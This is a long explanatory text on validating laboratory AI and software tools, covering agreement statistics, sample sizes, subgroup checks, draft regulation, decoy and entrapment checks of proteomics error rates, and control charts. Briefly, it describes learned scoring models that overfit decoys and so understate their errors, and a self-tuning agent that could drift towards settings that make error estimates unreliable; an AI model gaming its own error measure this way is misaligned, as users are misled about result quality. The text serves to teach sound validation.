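Repeat tests of an image model have to start from the physical sample, since running the same file three times will only show that the model gives the same answer each time. Cutting, staining and scanning the tissue again, on another day and preferably with another operator, shows how much the answer depends on the steps before the software analysis.

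### Agreement that hides a failure

When a tool sorts samples into two groups, its results fit into a two-by-two table. Suppose a laboratory tests a blood-cell classifier on 1,000 white cells, of which 20 are blasts, a possible sign of leukaemia.

| | Reference standard: blast | Reference standard: other cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: blast | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Tool: other cell | 12 | 975 | 987 |
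| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool agrees with the reference standard on 983 cells out of 1,000, or 98.3%. It has also missed most of the blasts. Two other measures separate these facts:

sensitivity = blasts that the tool found / all blasts = 8/20 = 40%

specificity = other cells that the tool labelled correctly / all other cells = 975/980 = 99.5%

Overall agreement mostly measures performance on the common class. A program that never reported a blast would score 98.0%, only slightly less than this one.

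Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, helps here, but only if the laboratory calculates it on the right categories. For "blast" against "other cell", chance alone would produce agreement of

0.013 × 0.020 + 0.987 × 0.980 = 0.9675

so kappa is (0.983 − 0.9675) / (1 − 0.9675), or about 0.48, which is poor for a laboratory tool. But suppose the other 980 cells are 600 neutrophils, 300 lymphocytes and 80 monocytes, and the tool's only mistakes are to label 12 blasts as lymphocytes and five lymphocytes as blasts. Chance agreement over the four cell types is then just 0.459, and kappa rises to 0.97. The tool has made exactly the same mistakes. A vendor who quotes a single kappa for all cell types may be giving a correct figure that is useless for the question the hospital cares about.

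In the UK swab study, the laboratory compared self-taken swabs with those a clinician took from the same patient, and required at least 95% agreement. For throat swabs, it added stored results until about 10% were positive for chlamydia and 13% for gonorrhoea, and agreement was 96% and 97%. Adding positives was right, but the agreement limit was still too weak. In 200 pairs with 20 infections, 96% agreement would leave eight disagreements. If all eight were infections that the self-taken swab missed, its sensitivity would be only 60%. There is no sign that this happened, but a separate limit for sensitivity would have ruled it out.

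The share of negative results that are correct can mislead in the same way. UKHSA gives the example of a disease that 5% of patients have. Guessing that every patient is healthy, without any test, would be right 95% of the time. A test that misses half of all cases can sound excellent because 97% of its negative results are correct.

Adding positive samples to a study also raises the share of a tool's positive results that are correct. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. In a study where a third of the samples are positive, about 90% of its positive results are correct. In routine work where 2% are positive, only about 28% are, because false alarms from the many negative samples outnumber the real cases. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the proportions change, as long as the positive samples are equally difficult.

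Both measures also depend on where the laboratory sets the threshold, and the Galveston figures mix two thresholds. The program rated 91% of the cancerous slides as high probability and the rest as medium. Thaker counted both ratings as detection and reported a sensitivity of 100%. But he gave a specificity of 99% "for a high readout", because the program rated only two benign slides high. If only a high rating counts as detection, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 99%. If a medium rating also counts, sensitivity is 100%, but the specificity is unknown because Thaker does not report how many benign slides were rated medium. One of the hospital's pathologists told Albert that she looks first at the slides rated medium or high, so the missing number matters in daily work.

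### Agreement between measurements

Sensitivity and specificity do not suit a tool that reports a quantity. For example, a program might estimate what percentage of tumour cells carry a certain protein, and the laboratory might compare it with a slow count by hand. On ten samples, the program's figure minus the count comes to

+1, +4, +2, +5, +3, +2, +6, +3, 0, +4 percentage points

The mean difference is +3.0, which estimates the program's bias relative to the count. The standard deviation of the differences is 1.8, and it contains scatter from both methods. The two combine into the limits of agreement:

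mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

Here the limits run from −0.6 to +6.6, and about 95% of the differences should fall between them if they roughly follow a bell curve. The laboratory then has to decide whether an error of six or seven percentage points would matter to a patient. If doctors give a drug when at least 20% of the cells carry the protein, the tool would on average report 21% for a patient with 18%, and that patient would get the drug.

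A correlation coefficient would miss this completely. If every reading were exactly three points too high, the program and the count would correlate perfectly.

The mean difference can also hide a bias that grows with the quantity being measured. The glucose analyser that reads 8% high is off by 0.4 mmol/L at a true value of 5 mmol/L and by 1.6 at 20. Plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements shows this trend. Ten samples are also far too few for real use, because the limits would shift considerably with another ten.

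### How many cases are enough

A tool that makes no errors in a test has not shown that its error rate is zero. Suppose its true error rate is *p*. The chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5% and *n* is 60, this comes to 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So a tool that is wrong once in 20 cases would pass a 60-case test without a single error about one time in 22. By the usual convention, people reject an error rate only if it would have produced so clean a result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives the rule of three:

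highest error rate still compatible with no errors ≈ 3/*n*

If a tool makes no errors in 60 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. With 300 error-free cases, that limit falls to about 1%. If one error turns up, the laboratory would have needed 93 cases, with no other errors, to meet the 5% limit. It can't drop the case with the error or keep adding samples until the result looks good, because the calculation assumes that it chose the number of cases in advance.

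The *n* in the formula is the number of cases in which the error in question could have occurred. For missed cancers in Galveston, *n* is 104, not 318, so a true miss rate of nearly 3% would be compatible with the perfect score. The true rate could be even higher if the 104 slides came from far fewer patients, because slides from one patient resemble each other and so contain less information than the same number of independent cases. A single prostate biopsy there can run to 36 slides.

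Finding enough examples of a rare class can take many patients. If one patient in 50 has blasts, a laboratory that takes patients as they come needs about 3,000 to find 60 with blasts. Most laboratories will have to search their archives or borrow samples.

The rule also applies only to the conditions of the test. Three hundred error-free slides from one bottle of stain provide good evidence of how the tool handles the cells, but almost no evidence of how it will handle the next bottle, a new scanner or a new group of patients. A laboratory should therefore choose 300 samples spread over several months and stain batches over 300 from one week.

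### Subgroups

The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a failure of this kind in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company had built a tool that read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every proposal. When Bhandari and his client sorted several months of results by site, they saw that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Its reports lacked words such as "sterile", so the model rated every problem there low or medium, including some that should have been high.

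Breaking down the test results by site before the tool went into use would have caught this, if the test had included the packaging site. Under the draft Annex 22, test data should cover every relevant subgroup, such as each site, instrument, type of material or degree of severity, with enough cases in each for a reliable result. Limits may differ between subgroups.

If a tool makes no errors on 60 cases, 15 from each of four sites, it could still have an error rate of 18% at any one of them. A laboratory that checks 20 subgroups will probably find one where the tool does badly by chance. The practical course is to name in advance a few subgroups where there is reason to expect trouble, and to collect new samples from any that look bad.

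### What current guidance settles

The main rules require laboratories to test a tool before use and keep records, but hardly any set numerical requirements. The pathologist Jansen Seheult of the Mayo Clinic told Albert (2026) that the American rules do not specify a sample size or study design, which is "mostly left up to interpretation". IBMS prescribes no protocols or statistics and tells laboratories to do more testing where a wrong result could do more harm. It also lets them rely partly on another laboratory's data if the patients and equipment are comparable. UKHSA states that no fixed minimum is possible because requirements vary with the test.

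This is defensible, since a tool that sorts a work list does not need the same evidence as one that releases results. But it means that one accredited laboratory can test a product on 30 samples and another can test it on 3,000, and both can call it validated. Outsiders could tell the two apart if laboratories published how many cases of each important class they tested and what error rate that number rules out.

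*Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed advice on behalf of the College of American Pathologists (CAP). Its 15 recommendations cover risk assessment, the choice of data, software changes and staff training, as well as sample-size calculations and precision studies, according to CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts*. They are proposals and not formal guidelines, because the team thought too few studies of tools in clinical use had been published. By late 2025 Matthew Hanna, who chairs the college's AI committee, thought there would soon be enough. The committee was also writing a practical guide, from first idea to monitoring, which it planned to submit to a journal in 2026.

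An international standard on AI in medical laboratories is also in preparation. BSI's *BS ISO 24051-1 Medical laboratories* (2026) appears to be a draft for comment.

The draft Annex 22 has the most precise rules on test data, although it applies to drug factories, not hospitals. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it from July to October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments. The agency at first expected a final text by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft in November.

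The draft's content may also change. It covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes language models from any task with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Comments in the consultation supported allowing them, and EMA discussed the question at its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* in the summer of 2026. One obstacle is the requirement for independent test data. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the training data of language models are unknown, so a company cannot prove that they did not include its test cases. The company could largely avoid this problem by using test cases that it wrote or measured after the model's release.

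### Testing the tool alone or with its reviewer

Most AI tools in laboratories produce output for a person to use. William Jeck, a pathologist at Duke University, told Albert that it is "not entirely obvious" what to compare when testing one. A laboratory could compare the algorithm's answer with a pathologist's reading of the glass slide, or compare pathologists reading digital slides with and without the algorithm. *Computational pathology*, a survey of the field, treats these as separate kinds of validation and found that very few studies had done either with expert pathologists.

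Testing the tool alone is cheaper and easier to repeat. One person can run 300 samples overnight, and the result does not depend on who was on duty. It also shows the tool's errors before reviewers have corrected some of them, which is the best way to find a systematic error. In Bhandari's case, the reviewers did not help because each classification looked reasonable to them. Testing the tool and the team together, on samples without a separate reference standard, would have shown near-perfect agreement between them.

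Patients receive the result that the tool and the reviewer produce together, and nobody can calculate its quality by testing each separately. Suppose a program and a pathologist each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of cancers will be missed by both. If the same slides are difficult for both, they could miss the same 10%. And if the pathologist looks less carefully at slides that the program has rated low risk, the pair can do worse than the pathologist alone.

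People may also ignore a tool that works. Doctors at Emory University have largely disregarded a model that warns of bleeding in the brain, according to the radiologist Judy Wawira Gichoya in Albert's 2025 article. Many of its alerts are for patients who are probably in hospital because they have just had surgery, after which some blood is expected. The alerts may well be correct, so the model could have scored highly in a test that didn't involve doctors.

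A laboratory can measure how well pathologists and the tool perform together by having several pathologists read the same slides twice, once with the tool and once without. The readings should be some weeks apart so that the pathologists forget the slides, and half of them should start with the tool. This takes a lot of expert time, and the pathologists may be more careful than usual because they know it is a test. UKHSA nevertheless asks laboratories to assess performance across the whole workflow, not just the AI component.

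The draft Annex 22 lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, and may have to have every output reviewed. This is a risky way to save effort. A reviewer can correct a tool's occasional mistakes but is poorly placed to notice an error that leaves each result looking plausible, which thorough testing would have found.

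It is better to test the tool alone first, class by class, and then test it with its reviewers on a smaller set with many of the cases it got wrong. If software will release results without human review, testing the tool alone is enough. Galveston's program needs both tests because it sets the order in which pathologists see slides, before anyone has looked at them, and the pathologists then make the final diagnoses. The hospital's 318 slides are good evidence of how well the program orders slides, but they cannot show whether the pathologists' diagnoses are better with the program than without it.

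## Samples and data with known answers

Because a test before use cannot show whether a tool still works months later, a laboratory can mix items with known answers into the real work. The tool must have no way to distinguish these items from the others. If the software can recognise a test slide by its file name, or if staff use special settings for that slide, the result is poor evidence of how the tool performs on ordinary slides.

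The simplest sample with a known answer is a blank, which goes through every step with no sample in it and so reveals contamination and false background signals. A spiked sample contains a known added amount of a substance and shows whether the tool finds the substance and gets the amount right. A reference genome, DNA that specialists have already mapped by several methods, shows which variants a program misses or reports falsely. Simulated data reveal errors in the calculation because whoever wrote the simulation knows every true value. Pure-noise data contain nothing to find, so they show how often the tool reports false discoveries.

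A test item checks only the steps it passes through. Stored photographs of blood cells cannot reveal a problem with a new stain, for example, but a tube of blood that the laboratory has already counted can. Hospital laboratories run control samples of this kind every day and plot the results over time.

Researchers who identify proteins have taken the idea furthest, since one experiment produces thousands of identifications and nobody can check them all by hand.

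### From a spectrum to a peptide

A mass spectrometer records the masses and signal strengths of a peptide's fragments as a spectrum. To identify the peptide, a program starts with a database of the proteins that the sample might contain, about 20,600 for a human sample. It calculates which peptides the laboratory's enzyme would cut these proteins into, and which fragments each peptide would give. It then compares the measured spectrum with the predicted fragments of every peptide of about the right mass and keeps the best-scoring match.

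This suits data-dependent acquisition, in which the instrument picks out one kind of peptide at a time. In data-independent acquisition (DIA), the instrument breaks up everything within a range of masses at once, so fragments of many peptides appear in the same spectrum. Many DIA programs therefore start with a peptide from the database instead. They use trained models to predict its fragments and when it will leave the liquid column, then look for those fragments rising and falling together at about that time. According to the documentation of DIA-NN, one of the most popular of these programs, the human list has about 5 million entries, with a separate entry for each charge a peptide can carry.

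The program always finds a best match, even when the right peptide is not in the database. With so many candidates, some wrong peptides will also score well by luck. The program needs a cut-off score and an estimate of how many matches above it are wrong.

### How decoys estimate the false discovery rate

The usual solution is to shuffle or reverse each real peptide in the database (a target) to make a nonsense peptide (a decoy). The decoy has the same amino acids, and therefore the same total mass, but it breaks into different fragments. The software then matches each spectrum to the target or decoy that fits it best. Wrong matches are random, so they should fall on decoys about as often as on targets. If 99 decoy matches score above the cut-off, about 99 of the target matches above it are probably wrong.

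With *D* decoys and *T* targets above the cut-off,

estimated false discovery rate = (*D* + 1) / *T*

The added 1 makes the estimate slightly conservative. With 99 decoys and 10,000 targets, the estimate is 1%. The program uses the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimate within the user's limit, discards the decoys and reports the targets.

The false discovery rate is an average over many imagined repeats of the experiment. A particular list with a rate of 1% may contain 0.7% or 1.4% false entries, and nobody can observe the actual percentage.

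The rate also applies only to the list for which the program calculated it. Suppose a laboratory analyses 100 samples, and each sample's list contains the same 9,900 real peptides plus 100 false ones drawn at random from 5 million. Each list is 1% false, but the combined list contains 9,900 real peptides and nearly 10,000 false ones, so about half of it is wrong. This is why DIA-NN calculates a separate rate for the whole experiment. Chance errors seldom occur twice, so a laboratory can also remove most of them by keeping only peptides found in several samples. This does not remove the error if the software misidentifies a peptide as the same similar one every time.

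### How a learned score can spoil the estimate

Many programs add a step that learns to rank the matches better. Percolator, a common choice, trains a model on several properties of each match, using the decoys as examples of wrong matches. The decoys are then used again to estimate how many wrong matches are left.

Suppose 10,000 targets and 200 decoys score above the cut-off, and 200 of those targets are wrong. The decoys give an estimated error rate of about 2%, which is correct. If the model has memorised peculiarities of its decoys, it may push 100 of them below the cut-off but leave the wrong targets above it, because nothing in the training marked those targets as wrong. The estimate then drops to about 1%, although 2% of the targets on the list are still wrong.

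The standard defence is to score each match with a model that was not trained on it. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, explain how this can fail. One peptide often produces several spectra, and if these are split between the training and test sets, the model is tested on peptides it was trained on. The same problem arises when photographs of one patient's cells are split between the two sets.

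There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024), in *Reinvestigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control*, found a potential general problem in Percolator and a similar program, PeptideProphet. When they reanalysed the same data with a more standard form of decoy competition, they no longer had enough evidence to say that database searching itself was at fault.

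### Entrapment

Decoys can't reveal this failure, because the program can identify which peptides are decoys. Testers can detect it with a method called entrapment. Before running the program, they add peptides to the database that are not in the sample. The program treats these as ordinary targets and even makes decoys for them. The added peptides can come from another species, such as a plant, or from shuffling the real ones. Any that appear in the final list are errors.

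Let *N*_T be the number of original targets in the list, *N*_E the number of entrapment peptides in it, and *r* the ratio of entrapment to target entries in the database. Wen and colleagues analyse two estimates of the false share of the whole list:

lower bound = *N*_E / (*N*_T + *N*_E)

combined estimate = *N*_E (1 + 1/*r*) / (*N*_T + *N*_E)

The lower bound counts only visible errors, which are matches to entrapment entries. Wrong matches to original targets are hidden because they look like real findings. The combined estimate adds about 1/*r* hidden errors for each visible one, where *r* is the number of entrapment entries per target. This estimate tends to be too high because some targets are in the sample, so a match to one of them may be correct.

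Suppose *r* is 1, and a tool with a stated rate of 1% reports 9,900 targets and 100 entrapment peptides. The lower bound is 100/10,000, or 1%, and the combined estimate is 200/10,000, or 2%. The true share probably lies between them, so the test doesn't show whether the tool meets its stated rate. In a list of 10,000, 50 or fewer entrapment peptides would indicate that the tool meets the rate, and more than 100 would indicate that it exceeds it, though a result just past either limit could be chance.

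Adding more entrapment peptides narrows the gap. At *r* = 5, the combined estimate is only a fifth higher than the lower bound, but five-sixths of the database is false, which is very unlike normal use of the tool.

Wen and colleagues therefore propose a tighter upper estimate, for which every target needs its own shuffled partner:

paired estimate = (*N*_E + *A* + 2*B*) / (*N*_T + *N*_E)

Here *A* is the number of reported entrapment peptides whose partner fell below the cut-off, and *B* is the number whose partner passed the cut-off but scored lower. If the partner scored higher, it may well be in the sample, so the formula adds no hidden error. *B* counts double because, when both members of a pair are wrong, the target should score higher as often as the entrapment peptide does. If 50 of the 100 entrapment peptides in the example belong to *A* and 10 to *B*, the paired estimate is 170/10,000,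 or 1.7%. This is closer to the tool's 1%, but that figure is still in doubt.

They also tested the formulas on a mixture made from 18 known proteins. The database contained 636 castor-bean peptides for every peptide from the mixture. Any match to a castor-bean peptide had to be wrong, and a match to one of the 18 proteins was almost certainly right, so they could count the errors almost directly. The combined and paired estimates agreed closely with this count.

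### What the study found

Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment checks and judged only three valid as proof that a tool controlled its error rate. All three concerned data-dependent acquisition. Four of the others relied on the lower bound, which leaves out the hidden errors and so cannot show that a tool is safe. Eight used another formula:

(*N*_E / *r*) / *N*_T

In the example this gives 100/9,900, or 1.01%, which is close to the tool's 1% but not comparable with it. This calculation removes the known errors from the list before working out the false share, while the tool's 1% applied to the list with those errors included. If a check is invalid, the tool may still be good, but nobody has properly shown it.

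They then tested four established programs for data-dependent acquisition. These came out close to their stated rates, as expected, which suggests that the method does not simply fail every program. Next, they tested three DIA programs with a stated rate of 1%, running DIA-NN and Spectronaut on ten datasets each and EncyclopeDIA on four.

For peptides, 20 of the 24 results were inconclusive, two were valid and two were invalid. For proteins, 21 were invalid and three were inconclusive. None of the programs controlled the rate consistently. The ranges below run from the lower bound to the paired estimate. The peptide columns for these two programs count each charge separately.

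| Sample | DIA-NN, peptides | DIA-NN, proteins | Spectronaut, peptides | Spectronaut, proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample on a Lumos instrument | 0.9–1.7% | 2.1–2.6% | 0.7–1.3% | 2.0–3.0% |
| 100 cells | 0.9–1.6% | 1.3–1.8% | 0.9–1.7% | 1.8–2.9% |
| One cell | 2.3–4.7% | 2.0–3.5% | 3.8–7.6% | 3.0–5.6% |

Protein lists are harder to keep clean than peptide lists. Suppose 9,900 correct peptides come from 2,000 proteins, about five from each, while 100 false ones point to 100 different proteins absent from the sample. The peptide list is 1% false, but the protein list is 100/2,100, or nearly 5%, false. Programs have to estimate the error rate for proteins separately, and the study suggests they do this less well than for peptides. EncyclopeDIA did worst, with a protein error rate of 6.7–9.1% on the human sample in the table.

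Most of the other failures on ordinary samples were modest. A true error rate of 1.5% or 2% where the user asked for 1% will not ruin many studies. The single-cell result is more serious. Bringing DIA-NN's estimated error down to 1% would have required a stricter cut-off, which would have removed about a third of the peptides on its list. Most of those peptides are probably real, but the data do not support them at the stated confidence. Both programs probably did poorly because a single cell contains very little protein, so its true signals are weak and hard to separate from chance matches.

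Bad error control also distorts the choice of software. Laboratories often compare programs by how much they find at an estimated error rate of 1%, which gives an unfair advantage to a program that underestimates its errors. In an example from DIA-NN's documentation, the same data might yield 20,000 peptides at 1% and 30,000 at 2%. Liao and colleagues' self-tuning agent could drift towards settings that make the error estimate unreliable without anyone intending it.

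### Replies and retests

The study used DIA-NN 1.8.1 and Spectronaut 18.7, both of which have changed considerably since. Neither developer seems to have published a direct reply, but their own material shows their positions.

The documentation for DIA-NN 2.3.1 says that the program's FDR estimates were somewhat conservative in the developer's own tests and that there is "no 'one true way' to benchmark FDR". DIA-NN normally uses information about a peptide's protein when it calculates confidence in the peptide, and the documentation calls the setting that turns this off essential for testing peptide-level FDR by entrapment. Wen and colleagues do not list that setting among those they used, which is a reasonable objection to their peptide results if the older version worked the same way. The objection is weaker for their protein results, where most of the failures were.

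In October 2024 the developer had already added an experimental "Conservative" mode. According to DIA-NN's release notes, it limits any underestimate of the false discovery rate from an overfitted model to a factor of two. The developer states there that 99% of datasets do not need the mode, and recommends it mainly for benchmarks where cautious estimates are preferable. A user who sets a 1% rate and gets 2% may disagree, and single-cell data could easily be among the datasets that need it.

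Biognosys, which makes Spectronaut, points out in *Systematic Assessment of Entrapment Approaches in DIA Proteomics FDR Validation*, an undated poster abstract, that a carelessly built set of entrapment peptides can make a program look better or worse than it is. The abstract gives no error rates for Spectronaut, and neither do the company's *Spectronaut 21 Release Notes* (2026), which advertise an average of 10% more protein groups from new learned scoring. That increase is hard to interpret without a new estimate of the errors.

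*A comparison of peptide- and spectrum-centric search engines beyond bar charts*, by Berger, Tüshaus and colleagues, agrees only partly with the study. It tested DIA-NN 1.8.1, Spectronaut 18.5 and Chimerys. At a stated error rate of 1%, DIA-NN appeared to make 17% more identifications than the other two. When the researchers used entrapment to set the real rate at 1%, DIA-NN lost about 16% of its identifications and the others lost none, so all three then found about the same number. Several of the researchers are connected with MSAID, the company behind Chimerys, so an independent repeat would be useful. Spectronaut did well here but worse than DIA-NN on Wen and colleagues' single cell, which shows how much the results depend on the data.

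Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-dataset test on the current versions. A public site for such retests, ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment*, now supplies three runs of human blood plasma and a ready-made database, and uses Wen and colleagues' estimates to classify each submitted analysis as valid, inconclusive or invalid. It is still at an early stage and accepts output from DIA-NN, FragPipe and AlphaDIA, but not from Spectronaut. Laboratories can also run the test themselves with Wen and colleagues' free program FDRBench, which builds the entrapment database and does the calculations. The most useful test uses the kind of sample the laboratory analyses, because a program that passes on plasma may still fail on single cells.

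Developers of new tools have started to run these checks themselves. Yuliantoro and Li (2026), in *ProjDIA*, used both decoys and peptides from another species to check that their program's extra identifications did not come with more errors. The checks are harder to apply to AI models that write out a peptide's sequence directly from the spectrum, because these models don't search a database to which known wrong answers could be added. *De novo peptide sequencing rescoring and FDR estimation with Winnow* (2025) calls the lack of well-established error estimates the central weakness of these models. *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo* (2025) describes an alternative test in which the model had to rank each real peptide above 100 invented ones. Choosing from a list is probably easier than writing out a sequence, so a good result on this test may overstate the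 model's accuracy.

### When planted errors do not resemble real ones

Shuffled peptides are a good stand-in for matches that are wrong by chance, but many real errors have a specific cause. For example, the sample may contain a mutated protein that differs by one amino acid from the version in the database. The program finds most of the expected fragments and reports the standard version, and it will do so in every run because the two peptides are similar. Shuffling almost never produces a peptide this similar to the one in the sample, so neither decoys nor shuffled entrapment peptides can be used to measure how often this error happens.

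Chemical modifications cause the same problem. According to DIA-NN's documentation, 5–10% of reported peptide forms may be wrong in searches that start from a protein database and don't use special scoring. A test with scrambled sequences would detect few of these errors, because the amino acids can be right even when the attached chemical group is wrong.

Peptides from another species look more natural, but the species is hard to choose. Monkey proteins resemble human ones so closely that a match may not be an error. Plant proteins are so different that, in Wen and colleagues' tests, they were no better than shuffled peptides at imitating near-identical peptides. The chosen species may also be present as contamination. DIA-NN's documentation advises against using human proteins as the false entries in a non-human sample, since people shed skin and hair into their samples. DIA-NN's developer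 also tuned its error estimates to agree with tests that used a foreign species, so another test of that kind is less independent than it looks.

Madej and Lam object that testing a decoy-based program with shuffled peptides is circular. If shuffled peptides are unlike real errors, the program's estimate and the test will be wrong in the same direction, so they will agree. Wen and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that it does not affect the lower bound, which assumes only that the planted peptides are not in the sample. If planted peptides make up 3% of a list that should be 1% false, the program has failed, whatever its other errors look like. To conclude that a program has passed, one must also assume that it makes wrong matches to planted peptides at least as readily as to real ones. Entrapment is therefore better at showing that a program's error rate is too high than at showing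 that it is low enough.

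## Control charts for instruments and AI tools

Hospital laboratories test control samples every day, which can show when something changes, whereas an entrapment test checks a program only once. Staff plot the results on a control chart, with limits that the results seldom cross when the process is working properly. Laboratories have used these charts to check instruments since the 1950s. The same methods work for AI tools, although it is harder to decide what to plot.

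### Setting up a chart

Suppose a laboratory buys a large batch of control material for its glucose analyser and measures it once a day for 20 days while the analyser is working properly. The mean is 5.00 mmol/L and the standard deviation (SD) is 0.10. The ten glucose readings at the start of this subject had an SD of only 0.018 because they came from a single sitting. Over several weeks, changes in temperature, calibration and reagents add more scatter.

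The laboratory draws a line at the mean and more lines 1, 2 and 3 SD above and below it, then plots each day's control result. Laboratory staff call this a Levey-Jennings chart, after Levey and Jennings, who described it in 1950. With limits at 3 SD, any result from 4.70 to 5.30 is acceptable. If the analyser starts to read 8% high, the control result will be about 5.40, or 4 SD above the mean, and will probably cross the limit on the first day.

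If the analyser was already reading 8% high during the first 20 days, the centre line would be at 5.40 and the bias would look normal from then on. A control chart detects change, so a laboratory needs a separate comparison with a known value to find a bias that was there from the beginning.

Twenty results also give only a rough estimate of the SD, typically off by about 16%. If the estimate is 16% too low, the lines marked 3 SD are at about 2.5 SD, and false alarms will occur about once in 80 points instead of once in 370. Laboratories therefore recalculate the limits as results accumulate. They should leave out days with a known fault, but if they also leave out every result that looks odd, the limits will be too narrow.

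### The Westgard rules

Control limits at 2 SD catch more errors than limits at 3 SD, but they also reject many good runs. Westgard, in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, calculates that a laboratory using 2 SD limits would reject 9% of its good runs with two control measurements per run, and almost 18% with four. Limits at 3 SD reject only about 1%.

James Westgard combined several rules that each give few false alarms. A rule's name usually gives the number of results, then the limit, so 1-3s means one result beyond 3 SD.

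| Rule | Reject the run when | Error it usually indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One result is more than 3 SD from the mean | Random, or a large systematic error |
| 2-2s | Two results in a row are beyond 2 SD on the same side | Systematic |
| R-4s | In one run, one result is above +2 SD and another below −2 SD | Random |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row are beyond 1 SD on the same side | Systematic |
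| 10-x | Ten results in a row are on the same side of the mean | Systematic |

Glucose controls of 5.12, 5.15, 5.11 and 5.18 on successive days would each pass alone, since all are within 2 SD. But random scatter would seldom put four results in a row that high, so the 4-1s rule rejects the last run. The R-4s rule detects increased scatter rather than a shift. If a low control reads 2.2 SD too high and a high control in the same run reads 2.3 SD too low, the analyser is more likely to have become erratic than to have shifted. Westgard applies this rule only within a run, because the analyser could have shifted between runs.

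People who check charts by eye usually treat a single result beyond 2 SD as a warning to look at the other rules. A computer can apply all the rules every time, so the warning is unnecessary.

The rule that triggers an alarm suggests the cause but doesn't establish it. According to Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC*, a 1-3s alarm is likely to come from random error, such as an air bubble in one sample. But a large bias also tends to trigger 1-3s first, because the first result it affects is already far from the mean. In simulations reported in *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control* (Walker, Pearson and Schmidt, 2020), 84% of the alarms after a 3-SD shift came from 1-3s. Staff who assumed that such an alarm was random error would often overlook a systematic error.

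Staff often respond to a failed control by measuring it again, but a repeat is a poor test for a small shift. If the analyser has shifted by 1 SD, the new result will fall within the 2-SD limits 84% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the analyser is fine.

### How long a shift goes unnoticed

The run length is the number of points plotted before an alarm. If each point has the same chance *p* of crossing a limit, independently of the others, then

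average run length = 1/*p*

If a process is stable and its results follow a bell curve, 0.27% of points fall outside 3 SD, so a false alarm occurs on average once every 370 points. If the mean rises by 1 SD, the upper limit is only 2 SD above the new mean, and 2.28% of points cross it. An alarm then occurs on average once every 1/0.0228, or about 44, points.

Walker and colleagues simulated a million measurements for each size of shift. The table gives their detection rates for one control material and the average run lengths for the 3-SD limits, calculated from those rates.

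| Shift in the mean | Chance of an alarm per point, 3-SD limits | Average points to an alarm, 3-SD limits | Chance of an alarm per point, all five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 370 | 0.63% |
| 1 SD | 2.28% | 44 | 7.7% |
| 2 SD | 15.8% | 6.3 | 29.1% |
| 3 SD | 50.0% | 2.0 | 59.3% |
| 4 SD | 84.1% | 1.2 | 85.7% |

A 1-SD shift lasts for an average of 44 points before the 3-SD limits catch it, but about one time in ten it lasts for more than 100. A laboratory that runs one control and 300 patient samples a day would release around 13,000 shifted results in an average case.

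Whether a 1-SD shift matters depends on the test. For the glucose analyser, 1 SD is 2%. Few patients would notice a shift of that size, but it would turn a true 6.9 mmol/L into a reading of 7.04, just over the limit for diabetes. Walker and colleagues point out that looking for the cause of a harmless shift wastes time. If a 1-SD shift is harmless, the five rules together would raise an unproductive alarm at 7.7% of points.

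Westgard advises laboratories to decide first how large an error would matter medically, and then to choose rules that detect it at least 90% of the time with no more than 5% false rejections. An 8% bias on the glucose analyser is a 4-SD shift. If two controls both shift by 4 SD, the chance that at least one crosses a 3-SD limit is 1 − 0.16², or about 97%. The other rules would add almost nothing here, but they are more useful for a test with so much scatter that a harmful error is only 2 SD.

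Walker and colleagues go further and question whether two of the rules should be used at all. In their simulations, R-4s did not help detect shifts, and 10-x helped very little except with the smallest ones. The criticism of R-4s is a bit unfair because, as they acknowledge, that rule is meant to detect scatter. Their point about 10-x is stronger. In their experience, many laboratories treat it as a warning and then do nothing when it fires, so those laboratories might as well switch it off.

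Adding rules increases the number of false alarms. *Shewhart ARL*, from the documentation for the statistics program SigmaXL, gives figures for a similar set of eight tests. Used together, the tests detect a 1-SD shift in about 10 points instead of 44, but they also raise a false alarm about every 88 points instead of every 370.

### Moving averages and cumulative sums

A 3-SD limit applies to each point separately. If yesterday's result was 2.5 SD high and today's is 2.8 SD high, neither crosses the limit. Two other charts combine each new result with earlier ones, and both detect small shifts much sooner without more false alarms.

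The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) mixes each new result with the previous average:

*z*ᵢ = λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*z*ᵢ₋₁

Here *x*ᵢ is the new result and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The average starts at the process mean, μ. With λ = 0.25, today's result counts for 25%, yesterday's for 19%, the one before for 14%, and so on. The limits are

μ ± *L*σ √[ λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ) ]

where σ is the SD of single results and *L* is usually about 3. The last bracket makes the limits narrower for the first few points, when the average has had little time to vary.

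The advantage arises because averaging reduces random scatter but not a lasting shift, which is also why it could not remove the bias in the glucose readings. With λ = 0.25, the scatter of the plotted average settles at 0.38 SD, while a lasting 1-SD shift eventually raises the average by the full 1 SD. The shift is then 2.6 times the scatter instead of equal to it, so it is much easier to see.

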